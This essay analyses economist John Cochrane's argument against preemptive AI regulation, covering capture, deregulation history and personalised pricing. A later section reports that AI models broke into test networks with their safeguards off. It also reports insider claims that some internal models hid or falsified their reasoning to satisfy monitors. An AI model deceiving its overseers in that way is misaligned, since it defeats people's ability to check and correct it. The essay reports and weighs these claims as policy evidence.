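# John Cochrane's "Just Relax" case against preemptive AI regulation

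## Who Cochrane is and what he argues

John H. Cochrane is an American economist at the Hoover Institution, a public-policy research centre at Stanford University. He argues that governments should not regulate artificial intelligence until people have lived with it long enough to know what harm it does. He made the case in a 2024 essay, "AI, Society, and Democracy: Just Relax", and has since extended it in blog posts, interviews and short videos. Some of his opponents want pre-release approval, which would bar companies from releasing an AI model until a regulator has judged it safe.

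Cochrane, born in Chicago in 1957, studied physics at MIT and earned his doctorate in economics at Berkeley. He taught at the University of Chicago from 1985 until he moved to the Hoover Institution in 2015. Most of his research concerns finance and macroeconomics. He wrote *Asset Pricing*, a widely used graduate textbook on what determines the prices of stocks and bonds. In recent years he has worked on the fiscal theory of the price level, according to which inflation depends on whether people expect the government to repay its debts.

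He also writes a blog, The Grumpy Economist, where he has long criticized regulation. The post index in Personal Learnings' *The Grumpy Economist* includes attacks on rent and energy price controls from November 2025 and on European energy price caps from March 2026. He does accept some regulation. In June 2026 he urged the new chair of the Federal Reserve to focus bank regulation on the short-term debts that make bank runs possible, and to worry less about how risky a bank's assets are.

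Cochrane bases his case on the history of technology and the economics of government, and hardly at all on how AI systems work. He is not an AI researcher. In July 2026 he said on the podcast of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that he was so far "a light user" of AI because he was waiting to see which model turned out best.

### The essay and its occasion

The essay appeared in the Digitalist Papers, a collection on AI and democracy that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024) launched on 24 September 2024, in time for that November's US election. The editors wrote in Fortune (2024) that they borrowed the idea from The Federalist Papers, the eighteenth-century essays on how to govern the young United States. They asked 19 authors how a society should govern in the age of AI. The contributors listed at The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, include the law professor Lawrence Lessig,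 the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and two authors from OpenAI.

Several contributors looked for ways to use AI to help democracy, by building up the government's capacity or involving more citizens in decisions. Cochrane challenged an assumption behind much of the public debate, that AI threatens democracy and society and therefore needs extensive regulation. In *The Digitalist Papers*, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) highlights his line, "It is AI regulation, not AI, that threatens democracy."

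### Four terms and a test

Cochrane uses standard ideas from economics to argue against *preemptive regulation*, which means writing rules for a technology before anyone has observed the harm the rules aim to prevent. His example is an imaginary aircraft safety regulator in 1910, seven years after the Wright brothers first flew.

A *market failure* occurs when free exchange produces a worse result than people could achieve, for example because the trade harms someone outside it. A mill and its customers may both be happy to trade cheap cloth, even though dye from the mill pollutes the drinking water of the town downstream.

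*Public choice economics* studies politicians, officials and voters as people who follow their own incentives. When a senator votes for a sugar tariff, a public choice economist asks how many sugar growers live in the senator's state.

*Regulatory capture* happens when a regulator makes decisions that serve the industry or political group it should be governing. For example, a captured taxi commission might refuse licences to newcomers, which keeps fares high for existing owners.

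On the Cato podcast the host, Ryan Bourne, asked what could go wrong if AI developers had to satisfy a regulator before each release. Cochrane answered with a test that he thinks economists have always had and that his colleagues had forgotten. It starts from a presumption that markets work. Anyone who wants a rule must then

1. document a market failure,
2. show how the rule would fix it, and
3. consider how regulators have failed in the past and how this rule would avoid a repeat.

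Cochrane argues that the burden of proof lies wholly on those who want a rule. In his view, advocates of AI regulation have not taken even the first step of identifying a market failure, beyond the thought that AI "could do something".

A November 2026 video on personalised pricing, *Should AI Decide What You Pay?*, made clearer how demanding the test is as Cochrane applies it. The video was for Hoover's online magazine, Freedom Frequency. A company that prices this way uses data on each customer to work out the most they would pay, and charges that. Cochrane imagines an ice cream shop where one more sundae costs $2.72 to make. The shop charges one customer $7.53, the most he would pay. Cochrane, who came in yesterday, pays $5.22, and someone who values a sundae at only $2.73 pays $2.73. This looks unfair because the shop takes all the gain from every sale, but it sells as many sundaes as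 it would at a single price of $2.73. Everyone who values a sundae above its cost can still get one, and the extra money from the keener customers pays the rent.

Cochrane then gives two reasons for doubt. A shop needs only enough price discrimination to cover its fixed costs, and anything it takes beyond that is profit. And most price discrimination today works through loyalty schemes, discounts and haggling, which waste everybody's time. He therefore grants "a theoretical argument for regulation", but he rejects the regulation because he doubts that regulators are competent to handle the problem and because firms already have reason to fear their customers' anger. He adds that AI pricing costs almost nothing to run, so it might improve on coupons and haggling, and perhaps regulators should encourage it.

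### The argument in four premises

Cochrane writes as an essayist and does not number the steps of his argument. Chand Sooran quotes the essay at length in *Cochrane's Law*, an admiring Substack post, and the quoted reasoning can be reduced to four premises and a conclusion.

1. *Nobody can foresee a new technology's social effects.* Cochrane runs through inventions from movable type to Twitter and says that commentators have never predicted the political and social outcome of any of them. Even in hindsight, he adds, historians do not agree whether the industrial revolution helped or hindered democracy.
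2. *People can deal with harms as they appear.* Looms, cars, aeroplanes and nuclear power all had dangerous side effects, and by his account there was always time to learn about them, correct them and, where necessary, regulate.
3. *Regulators lack the information they would need, and interested parties capture them.* Planners never know what market prices convey about costs and wants, and established firms use regulation to keep out competitors.
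4. *Rules on AI that communicates become censorship.* A chatbot passes knowledge from some people to others, so an official who decides whether the chatbot is safe also decides what it may tell them.

*Therefore* governments should wait, and make rules for AI only when experience has shown what the problems are.

Ignorance about the future supports Cochrane's case for waiting only if there will be time to respond, as he claims. Otherwise, someone who has no idea what AI will do could just as well conclude that everyone should go slowly. His complaints about regulators depend less on this ignorance. Even if officials could foresee the effects of AI perfectly, they might write rules that suit the largest companies or use their power over chatbots to suppress criticism, and Cochrane would still object.

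Cochrane also argues that delay does harm, as it did, for example, when vague fears led governments to block genetically modified crops and nuclear power. He thinks that asking only about the dangers of AI distorts people's view of the risks, an error he calls "narrow-focus bias". If people were asked instead what endangers the economy, society and democracy, he expects that war between major powers, a deadly pandemic and the unravelling of American political institutions would rank well above AI.

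### Three views he does not hold

Cochrane advises people to relax about AI, but he also hopes for a great deal from it. On the Cato podcast, he said he hoped it would be one of the defining technologies of the age, as the steam engine was in the 1830s and the internet in the 1990s. The comparison also limits how much growth he expects. Long-run growth in the United States has stayed near 2 percent a year, at times reaching 3 or 3.5, and he points out that even the greatest inventions never brought the 10 or 15 percent that some technologists forecast.

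His own experience has also made him more enthusiastic. In *Refine*, Cochrane (2026) describes giving a draft of a booklet on inflation to an AI tool that comments on academic papers. He ranked its comments with the best he had received in his career. They identified the main argument of an 80-page text, criticized part of the evidence as circular, and pointed out a stray minus sign in the solution of a differential equation. He said he would use the tool regularly from then on, which seems slightly at odds with the description "light user" five months later.

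Cochrane accepts that AI will bring dangers, including some that nobody has thought of, but he disputes that a rule written today would help against them. "Of course AI is not perfectly safe," he writes in the essay's conclusion, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI, Society, and Democracy* reprints. He expects radical changes, most of them for the better "but not all". When Bourne suggested that cyberattacks, fraud and military misuse might be greater dangers than job losses, Cochrane ranked "the unknown unknowns" higher still.

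In the essay, Cochrane accepts regulation "where necessary", once "a concrete understanding of the problems has emerged". He thinks gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter viruses in ways that can make them more dangerous, needed more regulation. He believes such work almost certainly caused the Covid-19 pandemic, though this is still disputed. On the podcast, he also agreed that the advance purchase of mRNA vaccines had been a success, and he credited the government with good work in basic research.

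Sooran's post blurs this last point. "Cochrane's Law" is Sooran's phrase, and he defines it as a policy of not regulating a new technology until there is enough experience to understand its "full impact". That is much stricter than Cochrane's own condition, which is only a concrete understanding of the particular problem a rule is supposed to solve. If historians still cannot agree on what the industrial revolution did to democracy, nobody will ever understand the full impact of a new technology, and Sooran's version would rule out regulation permanently.

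### What he would do instead

The essay closes with a reply to the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, who had warned against leaving the protection of institutions to technology entrepreneurs. Cochrane answers that society will adapt to AI as it always has. His first remedy is competition, under which a firm whose product harms or mistreats people should lose customers to a rival. The pricing video suggests how this would work. In it, he says sellers are anxious not to look like price gougers, and he tells shoppers to use their own AI agents against the software that sets prices.

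Cochrane thinks the government should enforce the rule of law, and he wants "a government of rights, not of permissions". A company could then act without first asking an official, and would answer afterwards if it had broken the law or injured someone. Such a system would give courts much of the work that a regulator would otherwise do, though Cochrane does not mention courts in the conclusion.

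He leaves everything else to "our institutions", by which he means civil society, the media and universities as well as federal agencies. Their job is to detect problems and remedy them as they occur. Journalists might expose a harmful product, for example, and researchers might measure the damage. In the conclusion, he does not say which institution would handle which kind of harm, or how fast. He may also see a place for welfare spending. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *John Cochrane on why regulation is the wrong tool for AI* quotes a phrase, apparently from the essay, about a "broad safety net that cushions all misfortunes".

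### His statements on AI, 2024 to 2026

- 19 August 2024: In Chicago Booth Review's *I'm Ready to Be Automated*, Cochrane considers what language models will do to his own sideline of blog posts and opinion pieces. Cheaper writing could enlarge the market for commentary, he argues, so that its producers earn more in total even at a lower price.
- 24 September 2024: Stanford launches the Digitalist Papers, with "Just Relax" among the essays.
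- 30 September 2024: He discusses the claim that AI threatens democracy in a broadcast interview, which Audioboom's *PREVIEW* advertises.
- 24 February 2026: He reviews the AI refereeing tool on his blog and calls it "revolutionary".
- July 2026: "You must be kidding," he writes on X, as Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reports. He is answering the "We Must Act Now" statement of 13 July, in which economists and AI researchers called for action to understand and steer AI's economic effects.
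- Later in July 2026: He explains his objections on the Cato podcast. Bourne, in *That Economists' Statement About AI*, places the episode in the week after the statement.
- 17 November 2026: He defends personalised pricing by AI, and complains that politicians and the Federal Trade Commission are moving against it before anyone understands it.

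## Can AI's effects be foreseen, and is there time to wait?

Cochrane's case for waiting rests on the claims that nobody can foresee what a new technology will do to society and that people will have time to deal with the harms once they appear. In the conclusion of "Just Relax," he illustrates the thinking he opposes with a passage by Daron Acemoglu, although Acemoglu also believes that AI's effects are unforeseeable.

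### The exchange with Acemoglu

The passage comes from Acemoglu's April 2024 article in Diplomatic Courier about "creative destruction", the process by which new technologies and firms displace old ones. Acemoglu grants that societies which always resist this process stagnate. But he regards the destruction as a harm that governments can sometimes reduce, and he thinks Silicon Valley has learned to celebrate it. He writes that social and economic relations are so complex that disrupting them can have all kinds of unforeseen consequences. He concludes that society should give much more attention to what AI could do to its institutions.

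Cochrane agrees about the complexity but draws the opposite conclusion. In the extract at The Volokh Conspiracy, he argues that if nobody can foresee the consequences, the political and regulatory state is "incapable of doing anything about it". He also asks who Acemoglu means by "we", and who would decide on the "proper balance" between innovation and democratic input that Acemoglu wants.

Neither conclusion follows from complexity alone. Acemoglu must also assume that care helps even when nobody knows what is coming. Sometimes it does, as when a town that cannot predict the next flood keeps houses off the low ground. Cochrane must also assume that a government can do nothing useful without a forecast. But he wants institutions to remedy problems as they occur, so this assumption must stop being true by then. Society will be just as complex, but people will have seen the harm. His argument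 therefore depends on harm appearing early enough, and on a small enough scale, for people to learn from it.

Cochrane's quotation from Acemoglu replaces a supporting example with an ellipsis. Acemoglu had written that Facebook and other platforms never set out to poison public debate, but did so by moving fast and asking forgiveness afterwards. Cochrane would not accept the example. On the Cato Institute podcast, he listed the fear that Twitter would "rot everybody's brains" among passing scares, along with overpopulation and exhausted resources. After some twenty years of social media, researchers still disagree about how much harm it has done, which is a problem for anyone who expects experience to make social harms clear.

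Acemoglu had been more specific in *Harms of AI* (2023), which discusses potential harms from AI's current path in areas such as competition, inequality and democracy. He does not expect AI to become all-powerful soon, either. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 he was sceptical that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly any mental work a person can, was close. The two economists are arguing mostly about gradual damage to institutions.

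### Checking the history

Cochrane's historical examples, which Sooran quotes in full, are either technologies that people made safe through experience or technologies that governments blocked out of fear.

Aviation is Cochrane's best example of learning by experience. He asks whether a safety regulator in 1910 could have written the rule book for the Boeing 737 without killing air travel, and the answer is surely no. The United States left flying almost unregulated until the Air Commerce Act of 1926, in which Congress told the Commerce Department to license pilots, certify aircraft as airworthy and investigate crashes. By that decade fatal accidents were "disturbingly numerous", according to the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank quoted by MIT. The learning continued long afterwards, and many people died in the process. Higgins, in *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*,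 puts the deaths in civil aviation since the first powered flight at about 185,000, though the risk on US airlines is now close to zero.

Aviation's history from 1926 on fits Cochrane's case less well. Industry leaders had asked for federal rules because they thought the public would not trust aeroplanes without them. From then on, an airline needed a certificate for an aircraft before carrying passengers in it between states. This was a form of pre-release approval, introduced when only a few thousand Americans a year travelled by airline, and air travel boomed under it. The rules have not made the 737 perfectly safe, since two crashes of the 737 Max killed 346 people. In *The Risk of Too Much Air Safety Regulation*, Weisman and Van Doren (2020) recount those crashes but warn that regulators can endanger travellers by trying to make flying safer. For example, higher fares might lead more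 people to travel by road, where they are more likely to die.

The Chinese treasure fleet is a weaker example. Cochrane writes that China's emperors banned ocean voyages in 1430 because they feared the merchants' power, and he adds on the podcast that they burned the ships and the plans. The date is slightly off, since the last of Admiral Zheng He's seven expeditions sailed in 1431 and returned in 1433. More importantly, the fleet belonged to the emperor. The court stopped paying for a very expensive project of its own while it also had to defend the Mongol frontier. The dynasty had banned private overseas trade in 1371, decades before the fleet existed. That ban shows rulers suppressing commerce to keep control, but it had little to do with fear of a new technology.

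Genetically modified crops support Cochrane's case better, though he gets a fact wrong. He writes that vitamin-A rice "has saved the eyesight of millions", but hardly anyone has been able to eat it. He was right on the podcast, where he complained that children *can't* get the rice. Peter Beyer and Ingo Potrykus announced Golden Rice in 2000, after altering the plant so that its grains contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. *Public health, golden rice and irrational fear* (2023), a blog post, quotes a press article that blames restrictions for keeping the rice from people whose lives it could save. The Philippines approved it for farmers in 2021, but a court there revoked the permit in 2024.

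The correction strengthens his argument, because children lost their sight while the rice sat unused, and that is a harm of precaution. Nobody knows how great that harm is, because vitamin A capsules supply the same vitamin wherever health services manage to deliver them. He also exaggerates when he says Europe has "essentially banned" genetically modified foods. European farmers grow very few such crops, but the EU imports a great deal of modified soya for animal feed.

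Cochrane lists nuclear power with looms, cars and aeroplanes as a technology whose dangers people addressed as they emerged, but he also says that regulators killed it in the 1970s over fears of small doses of radiation. In fact, the United States regulated civilian reactors from the start, because the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required a company to get a licence before building one. Cochrane is right that too much caution about nuclear power did terrible harm, since air pollution from coal plants has killed far more people than reactors have. But regulation was only one cause of the decline. Orders for US reactors also collapsed in the 1970s because demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected and borrowing became expensive.

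### Harms that someone saw coming

Cochrane chose his cases of blocked technology to illustrate excessive fear, so the fear is excessive in every one. They show that precaution can do great harm, but not how often it does. Estimating that would require a list of technologies chosen without regard to how they turned out, and some of those would count against his argument.

In 1925 the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that leaded petrol would poison the public so gradually that nearly everyone would be using it before the government recognized the danger. The United States finished removing lead from fuel for road vehicles in 1996.

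Early government action reduced the harm from CFCs, gases once common in spray cans and refrigerators. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that these gases would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, seven years before scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica.

The case of thalidomide, a sedative, bears on Acemoglu's missing premise. US law already required drug companies to give officials evidence of safety before selling a new drug. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, kept asking for more evidence on thalidomide. Her first worry was nerve damage. The drug caused birth defects in roughly 10,000 children elsewhere, but the delay prevented most of the birth defects it would have caused in the US. A general requirement for evidence protected people from a harm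 that the officials who wrote the law did not know about.

Caution does not always stop a technology from developing, either. In 1974, according to the Genetic Literacy Project (2023), genetic engineers called for a moratorium on potentially dangerous work in their own field. The next year they agreed to resume under graded laboratory precautions. US officials later relaxed the rules as the experiments proved safe, and the biotechnology industry grew in the meantime.

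Cochrane could reply that these were mostly physical harms, which scientists can work out from chemistry or detect in a trial, whereas he was writing about technology's effects on society and politics. That is a fair reading of an essay on democracy, but it means his claim covers much less of the debate about AI. Perhaps nobody can predict what chatbots will do to elections in twenty years, but researchers can test whether a particular model can break into a company's network.

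### Narrow focus and dangerous viruses

Cochrane also distrusts fears about AI because of narrow-focus bias. Experts who spend a day discussing the dangers of AI will go home more worried about AI than experts who spend the day listing threats to society in general.

This seems right about panels, but it is less useful for deciding on a rule, because a small danger may be cheap to reduce. People fit smoke alarms even though heart disease is more likely to kill them than fire. AI also cannot always be separated from the threats that Cochrane ranks above it, such as a pandemic. Smith and Naam (2026), in *AI biosecurity*, call the danger of AI-designed pathogens the most pressing issue facing humanity. They argue that natural viruses kill people by accident, but someone could use AI to design one that kills on purpose. If they are right, some of what Cochrane counts as pandemic risk is a risk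 from AI.

Cochrane does want governments to regulate gain-of-function research on viruses. If he is right that this research caused Covid-19, the accident that made the danger obvious killed millions of people, and a rule could have saved them only if governments had adopted it beforehand. That would conflict with his claim in the same essay that there has "always been time to learn".

Cochrane might answer that virologists understood the danger long before 2019, since viruses had escaped from laboratories before. A regulator could then have acted on a concrete understanding of the problem without waiting for a catastrophe. This standard is sensible, and more cautious than the advice to relax. But understanding a problem does not guarantee a quick response. In *Caring, the problem within*, Wain-Hobson, a virologist who campaigns against dangerous virus research, writes that it took 13 years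 to get action on such work, which finally came through an executive order from President Trump. He leaves out some earlier steps, such as the US government's 2014 pause in funding for certain experiments, which it lifted three years later.

### When waiting pays: an illustration

An example with invented numbers shows how the decision depends on whether people can undo the harm. Suppose a rule is certain to cost society 2 units, and the harm it addresses has a 5 percent chance of happening. The rule's expected benefit is 5 percent times the share of the harm the rule prevents times the loss society suffers if it waits.

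| Can people correct the harm later? | Loss from waiting | Share the rule prevents | Expected benefit | Better choice at a cost of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 10 | one half | 0.05 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.25 | Wait |
| No | 100 | one half | 0.05 × 0.5 × 100 = 2.5 | Act |
| No | 100 | one fifth | 0.05 × 0.2 × 100 = 1 | Wait |

Uncertainty about the future does not favour either regulating now or waiting. If a rule costs 2 and would prevent half of a loss of 100, it is worth adopting when the chance of that loss is above 4 percent. Nobody can estimate the dangers of AI finely enough to tell a 3 percent chance, which would justify waiting, from a 5 percent chance, which would justify acting. Much therefore depends on whether people will have time to correct mistakes, and on how much good the rule would do.

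A fuller calculation would include the chance to learn. When better information is coming, it makes sense to prefer a reversible choice. That favours acting against a harm that no later rule can undo. But Cochrane could point out that governments seldom abolish agencies, so the rule may be hard to reverse too. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by giving the rule an expiry date.

### Harms that leave no second chance

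Human extinction is the extreme case of irreversible harm. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, who generally likes Cochrane's work, complained that he does not take this risk seriously enough. The commenter shares Cochrane's low opinion of regulators but argues that it favors an international pause on AI development over ordinary regulation, because officials would need less technical competence to run a pause.

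Cochrane cannot answer this objection with the historical record. People can compile a list of past technologies only because none of them killed everybody, so the list would look the same whether humanity had been safe all along or merely lucky. Even if there has "always been time" before, that is little evidence that there will be time to respond to a danger of this size, though this does not make extinction likely.

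In July 2026, Cochrane ranked "the unknown unknowns" above cyberattacks and the other dangers his host had mentioned. That made his position harder to defend, because if the worst dangers of AI are ones that nobody has thought of, nobody can know that they will be slow or correctable. He can fairly say that no legislator knows how to ban an unknown danger, but a government can prepare for surprises in other ways, for example by requiring companies to report accidents.

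Speed matters even for harms far short of extinction. The first federal aviation law in the United States came 23 years after the Wright brothers' first flight. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first AI model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network built by the UK government's AI Security Institute. By December, two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into the hardest network the institute had built, the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). They succeeded in every completed run without human help, although the designers had planted no way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

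The test conditions favoured the attacker because the testers had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A member of the public using the ordinary product would find it much harder to attack a real company. Still, Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now.

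### Does this meet Cochrane's own standard?

Cochrane accepts regulation once "a concrete understanding of the problems has emerged", which has probably happened for cyberattacks. OpenAI had decided in advance that a model would have "Critical" capability if, for example, it could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human intervention. After preliminary tests of Astra, the company said it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. Outside the laboratory, unreleased models were responsible for the hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026).

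Cochrane first asks anyone who wants a rule to name a market failure, and that is also easy to do for cyberattacks. The victim is usually not a party to the deal between the AI company and its customer, like a town downstream of a polluting mill. When his host raised cyberattacks, Cochrane replied that aeroplanes were dangerous at first too. But early aeroplanes mostly endangered the people who chose to fly in them.

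Cochrane would still have good reasons to object to a particular rule. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws, and a rule on releases would not have covered the unreleased models behind the Hugging Face hack. But these are objections to the remedy. It would be hard to maintain his July claim that advocates of regulation can point only to the idea that AI "could do something".

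The fear that people will lose control of AI systems is less concrete. Mills spoke to more than two dozen sources, who told her that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. The sources said some of these models have hidden their reasoning or written a false version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want companies to stop training new models. The sources are anonymous, and outsiders cannot examine the behaviour they describe from internal tests. Regulators would struggle to write a detailed rule when researchers have no technical solution.

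The companies' responses could give Cochrane's case some support. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that might slow its releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed part of one model's training to improve security. Judging by their statements, no regulator's approval regime forced either step. Employees also told Mills, however, that they feared executives would choose profits over safety. Cochrane assumes people will have time, but in September Anthropic's alignment lead, who works on making models do what people intend, wrote publicly that development was quickly becoming "too fast for us to keep safe".

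### Preparing without predicting

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a position between waiting and stopping. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to spread through the economy over decades because organisations change slowly even when inventions arrive quickly. They agree with Cochrane that drastic measures, such as restricting powerful models to a few licensed companies, could do more harm than good. For example, if everyone relied on a handful of models, a flaw in one could affect the whole economy.

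They argue that governments should build resilience now rather than wait, so that society can cope with whatever happens. Governments could require companies to report incidents, protect whistleblowers, pay for research on risks and strengthen defences against cyberattacks. These measures don't require a forecast of what AI will do, so most of Cochrane's reply to Acemoglu doesn't apply to them. For instance, a hospital that keeps offline copies of its patient records is better protected against an AI hacker, a human hacker and a burst pipe.

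Resilience works best against harms that people survive and can learn from. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will mostly cause harms of that kind, partly because they expect people to keep control of it. The cyber results give some reason to doubt their timetable, since an attacker can adopt a new model the day it comes out, while a hospital may take years to replace its old software. Better vaccines and disease surveillance would limit the deaths from an engineered pandemic but could not undo them. So for the worst dangers, Narayanan and Kapoor also have to assume that the first disaster will be small.

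## Would regulators do more good than harm?

The rest of Cochrane's case concerns the regulators themselves, whom he expects to protect large companies and censor chatbots.

### How capture works

Cochrane takes his account of regulatory capture from George Stigler, a Chicago economist who later won the Nobel prize. In a 1971 article, "The Theory of Economic Regulation", Stigler argued that industries usually seek out the regulations that governments adopt. A government can do things for a firm that the firm cannot do for itself, such as keeping out newcomers, holding back substitute products and fixing prices.

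Suppose a rule raises the bills of 100 million households by $3 a year each, which gives five firms an extra $60 million each. No household will fight over $3, and most will never hear of the rule, but each firm can afford to spend millions defending it. The firms offer politicians donations and their employees' votes, and the politicians provide the rule in return. The agency that administers it hears from the firms every week but almost never from the households, and some of its staff hope to work in the industry later. Third Bit's *Regulatory Capture* (2026) explains that Stigler did not think regulators had to be corrupt for this to happen.

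Cochrane adds that even honest officials lack the information that prices convey, an argument Friedrich Hayek made famous in 1945. When a copper mine floods, the price of copper rises and builders switch to plastic pipe, even if they never hear about the flood. An official who rationed copper would have to find out how much copper each builder could do without.

But prices include only the costs that buyers and sellers bear. A chatbot subscription does not cost more because one subscriber might use it to hack a hospital. Hayek's argument is therefore strong against officials who set prices or decide who may compete, and weaker against rules on harm to third parties.

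### What happened when the US deregulated

Cochrane's main evidence is the deregulation of telephones, airlines, broadcasting and trucking, which he dates to the 1970s, though much of it came in the 1980s. He says deregulation disproved all the stories about safety and harm to consumers.

Cochrane is largely right about prices and competition. From 1938 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between states, on which routes and at what fares. Stigler pointed out that it had never let in a new major airline. Airlines that flew only within California were outside the board's control and charged roughly half as much as interstate airlines for trips of similar length. Congress deregulated fares and routes in 1978. The economists Steven Morrison and Clifford Winston estimated that fares were then 10 to 18 percent lower than they would have been under the old formulas.

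Trucking deregulation followed in 1980, and the number of licensed carriers more than doubled within a decade. Truck drivers had shared in the gains from restricted competition. The economist Nancy Rose found that unionised drivers earned about 50 percent more than comparable workers before deregulation and less than 30 percent more afterwards.

The telephone industry is the closest precedent for Cochrane's suspicions about AI regulation. AT&T long forbade customers to connect other companies' devices to its lines, saying they might damage the network. In 1968 the Federal Communications Commission overruled AT&T in a case about the Carterfone, which linked two-way radios to the telephone system. The commission later wrote technical standards that any manufacturer could meet. The network kept working, and customers could buy cheap answering machines and modems.

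Air travel became safer too. Alfred Kahn, who led the Civil Aeronautics Board into deregulation, reported that accident rates from 1979 to 1990 were 20 to 45 percent below their earlier average, depending on the measure. Fatal truck crashes per mile also fell during the 1980s.

However, Congress had not deregulated safety. The Federal Aviation Administration continued to certify aircraft and license pilots, and in 1986 Congress tightened the rules for truck drivers by setting national licensing standards. These industries show that governments should be very reluctant to decide who may compete and at what price, but they cannot show what would have happened without safety rules.

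Deregulation is also hard to explain with the theory of capture. Most large airlines opposed it at first, as did the trucking companies and the Teamsters, the drivers' union. They lost even though they had everything Stigler thought an industry needed to win.

### A sundae at three prices

The sundae example in Cochrane's Freedom Frequency video on personalised pricing also shows how much a regulator would need to know. His three customers would pay at most $7.53, $5.22 and $2.73, and each sundae costs $2.72 to make. He does not work out what the shop would do if it had to charge everyone the same price. The comparison below uses his figures but is not his.

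| Pricing | Sundaes sold | Profit before rent | Buyers' gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone pays $7.53 | 1 | $4.81 | $0 | $4.81 |
| Everyone pays $5.22 | 2 | $5.00 | $2.31 | $7.31 |
| Everyone pays $2.73 | 3 | $0.03 | $7.29 | $7.32 |
| Each pays a personal price | 3 | $7.32 | $0 | $7.32 |

A shop that had to charge everyone the same price would choose $5.22. Personalized prices let it sell a third sundae, which raises the total gain by one cent, but they also shift $2.31 from customers to the shop. Cochrane accepts that the change is mostly a transfer, but he argues that customers own shares too, often through their pensions, and that governments should not redistribute income by interfering with efficient prices.

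Cochrane's better argument concerns fixed costs. If these three sales had to cover $6 of rent, a shop with one price would close and a shop with personal prices would survive. If the rent were $4, the shop would stay open either way, and personal pricing would mainly make its owner richer. A regulator who wanted to ban personal pricing only in the second case would have to know each shop's costs and what its customers would pay. Cochrane reasonably doubts that officials could do this.

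A disclosure rule requires much less knowledge. A New York law that took effect in 2025 makes many sellers tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. Cochrane relies on customers' anger to stop firms from overusing such pricing, and customers can't get angry about it unless they know it is happening.

### What AI companies want from government

On the Cato Institute podcast, Cochrane described an AI company that has put $100 billion into a model with "a half-life of about six months" and no profits. Such a company strongly wants to avoid having someone else build on its idea and undercut it. A rule requiring expensive tests before release would help keep such rivals out, as would a ban on open models, which anyone can download and modify. In the essay, Cochrane says Big Tech is already using safety fears to try to "squash open source and startups".

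Companies can benefit from those fears without inventing them. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, draws on the economist Bruce Yandle's account of bootleggers and Baptists. Baptists wanted liquor shops closed on Sundays for moral reasons, and bootleggers quietly agreed because they could then sell more. In AI, sincere safety campaigners could likewise win rules that suit the largest companies.

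Compliance costs can have the same effect. From the New World, a blog critical of AI regulation, cites an estimate that complying with one federal reporting rule might take a business up to 1,140 hours. At an assumed $200 an hour, that would cost $228,000. This hardly matters to a company with a $100 billion model, but it could pay for an engineer at a startup.

Some of the companies' behaviour fits Cochrane's account. The Hoover Institution's *The Regulatory State(s)*, a podcast episode from October 2026, describes AI leaders as "begging" Congress and the White House to step in. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that OpenAI has asked lawmakers to create new institutions to deal with AI's risks.

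Yet the industry has also fought rules, including ones aimed mainly at its largest firms. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, a safety bill for models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have set up a state Board of Frontier Models, according to the Internet Governance Project's *A Review of the Draft Report of the California Working Group* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. American Affairs' *Beyond Safetyism* (2025) describes how some Republicans close to the technology industry proposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in 2025, which would also have cancelled existing laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

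Campaign money has also gone to both sides. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political fund that started in 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports such rules. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, has said that technology investors turned to Trump because of the Biden administration's approach to AI. In a clip on Chicago Booth's *Can AI Even Be Regulated?*, he describes a plan to protect a few companies from competition and control them. If he is right, the plan is what Cochrane fears, but investors who stood to lose from it organised and helped to defeat it.

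Companies may also want rules for reasons that have little to do with startups. A single federal law could replace fifty state laws, which Patrick McLaughlin, Cochrane's colleague at Hoover, compares to the tolls that once slowed shipping on the Rhine. Companies may also hope that rules will win the public's trust, as airlines hoped in the 1920s.

Stigler's reasoning also applies to the absence of rules. If a company saves $60 million by skipping a safety test, and the resulting harm is spread thinly across millions of people, the company has a strong reason to lobby against the test. Third Bit's example of capture is the Minerals Management Service, the US agency that supervised offshore oil drilling. Safety records at the agency were false, and officials rubber-stamped inspection reports. The Obama administration abolished it after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill and divided its work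 among three new agencies. The industry had captured a regulator and used it to get less regulation. The remedy for this kind of capture is a stronger regulator, so the risk of capture alone cannot settle whether AI should have one.

### Limiting capture

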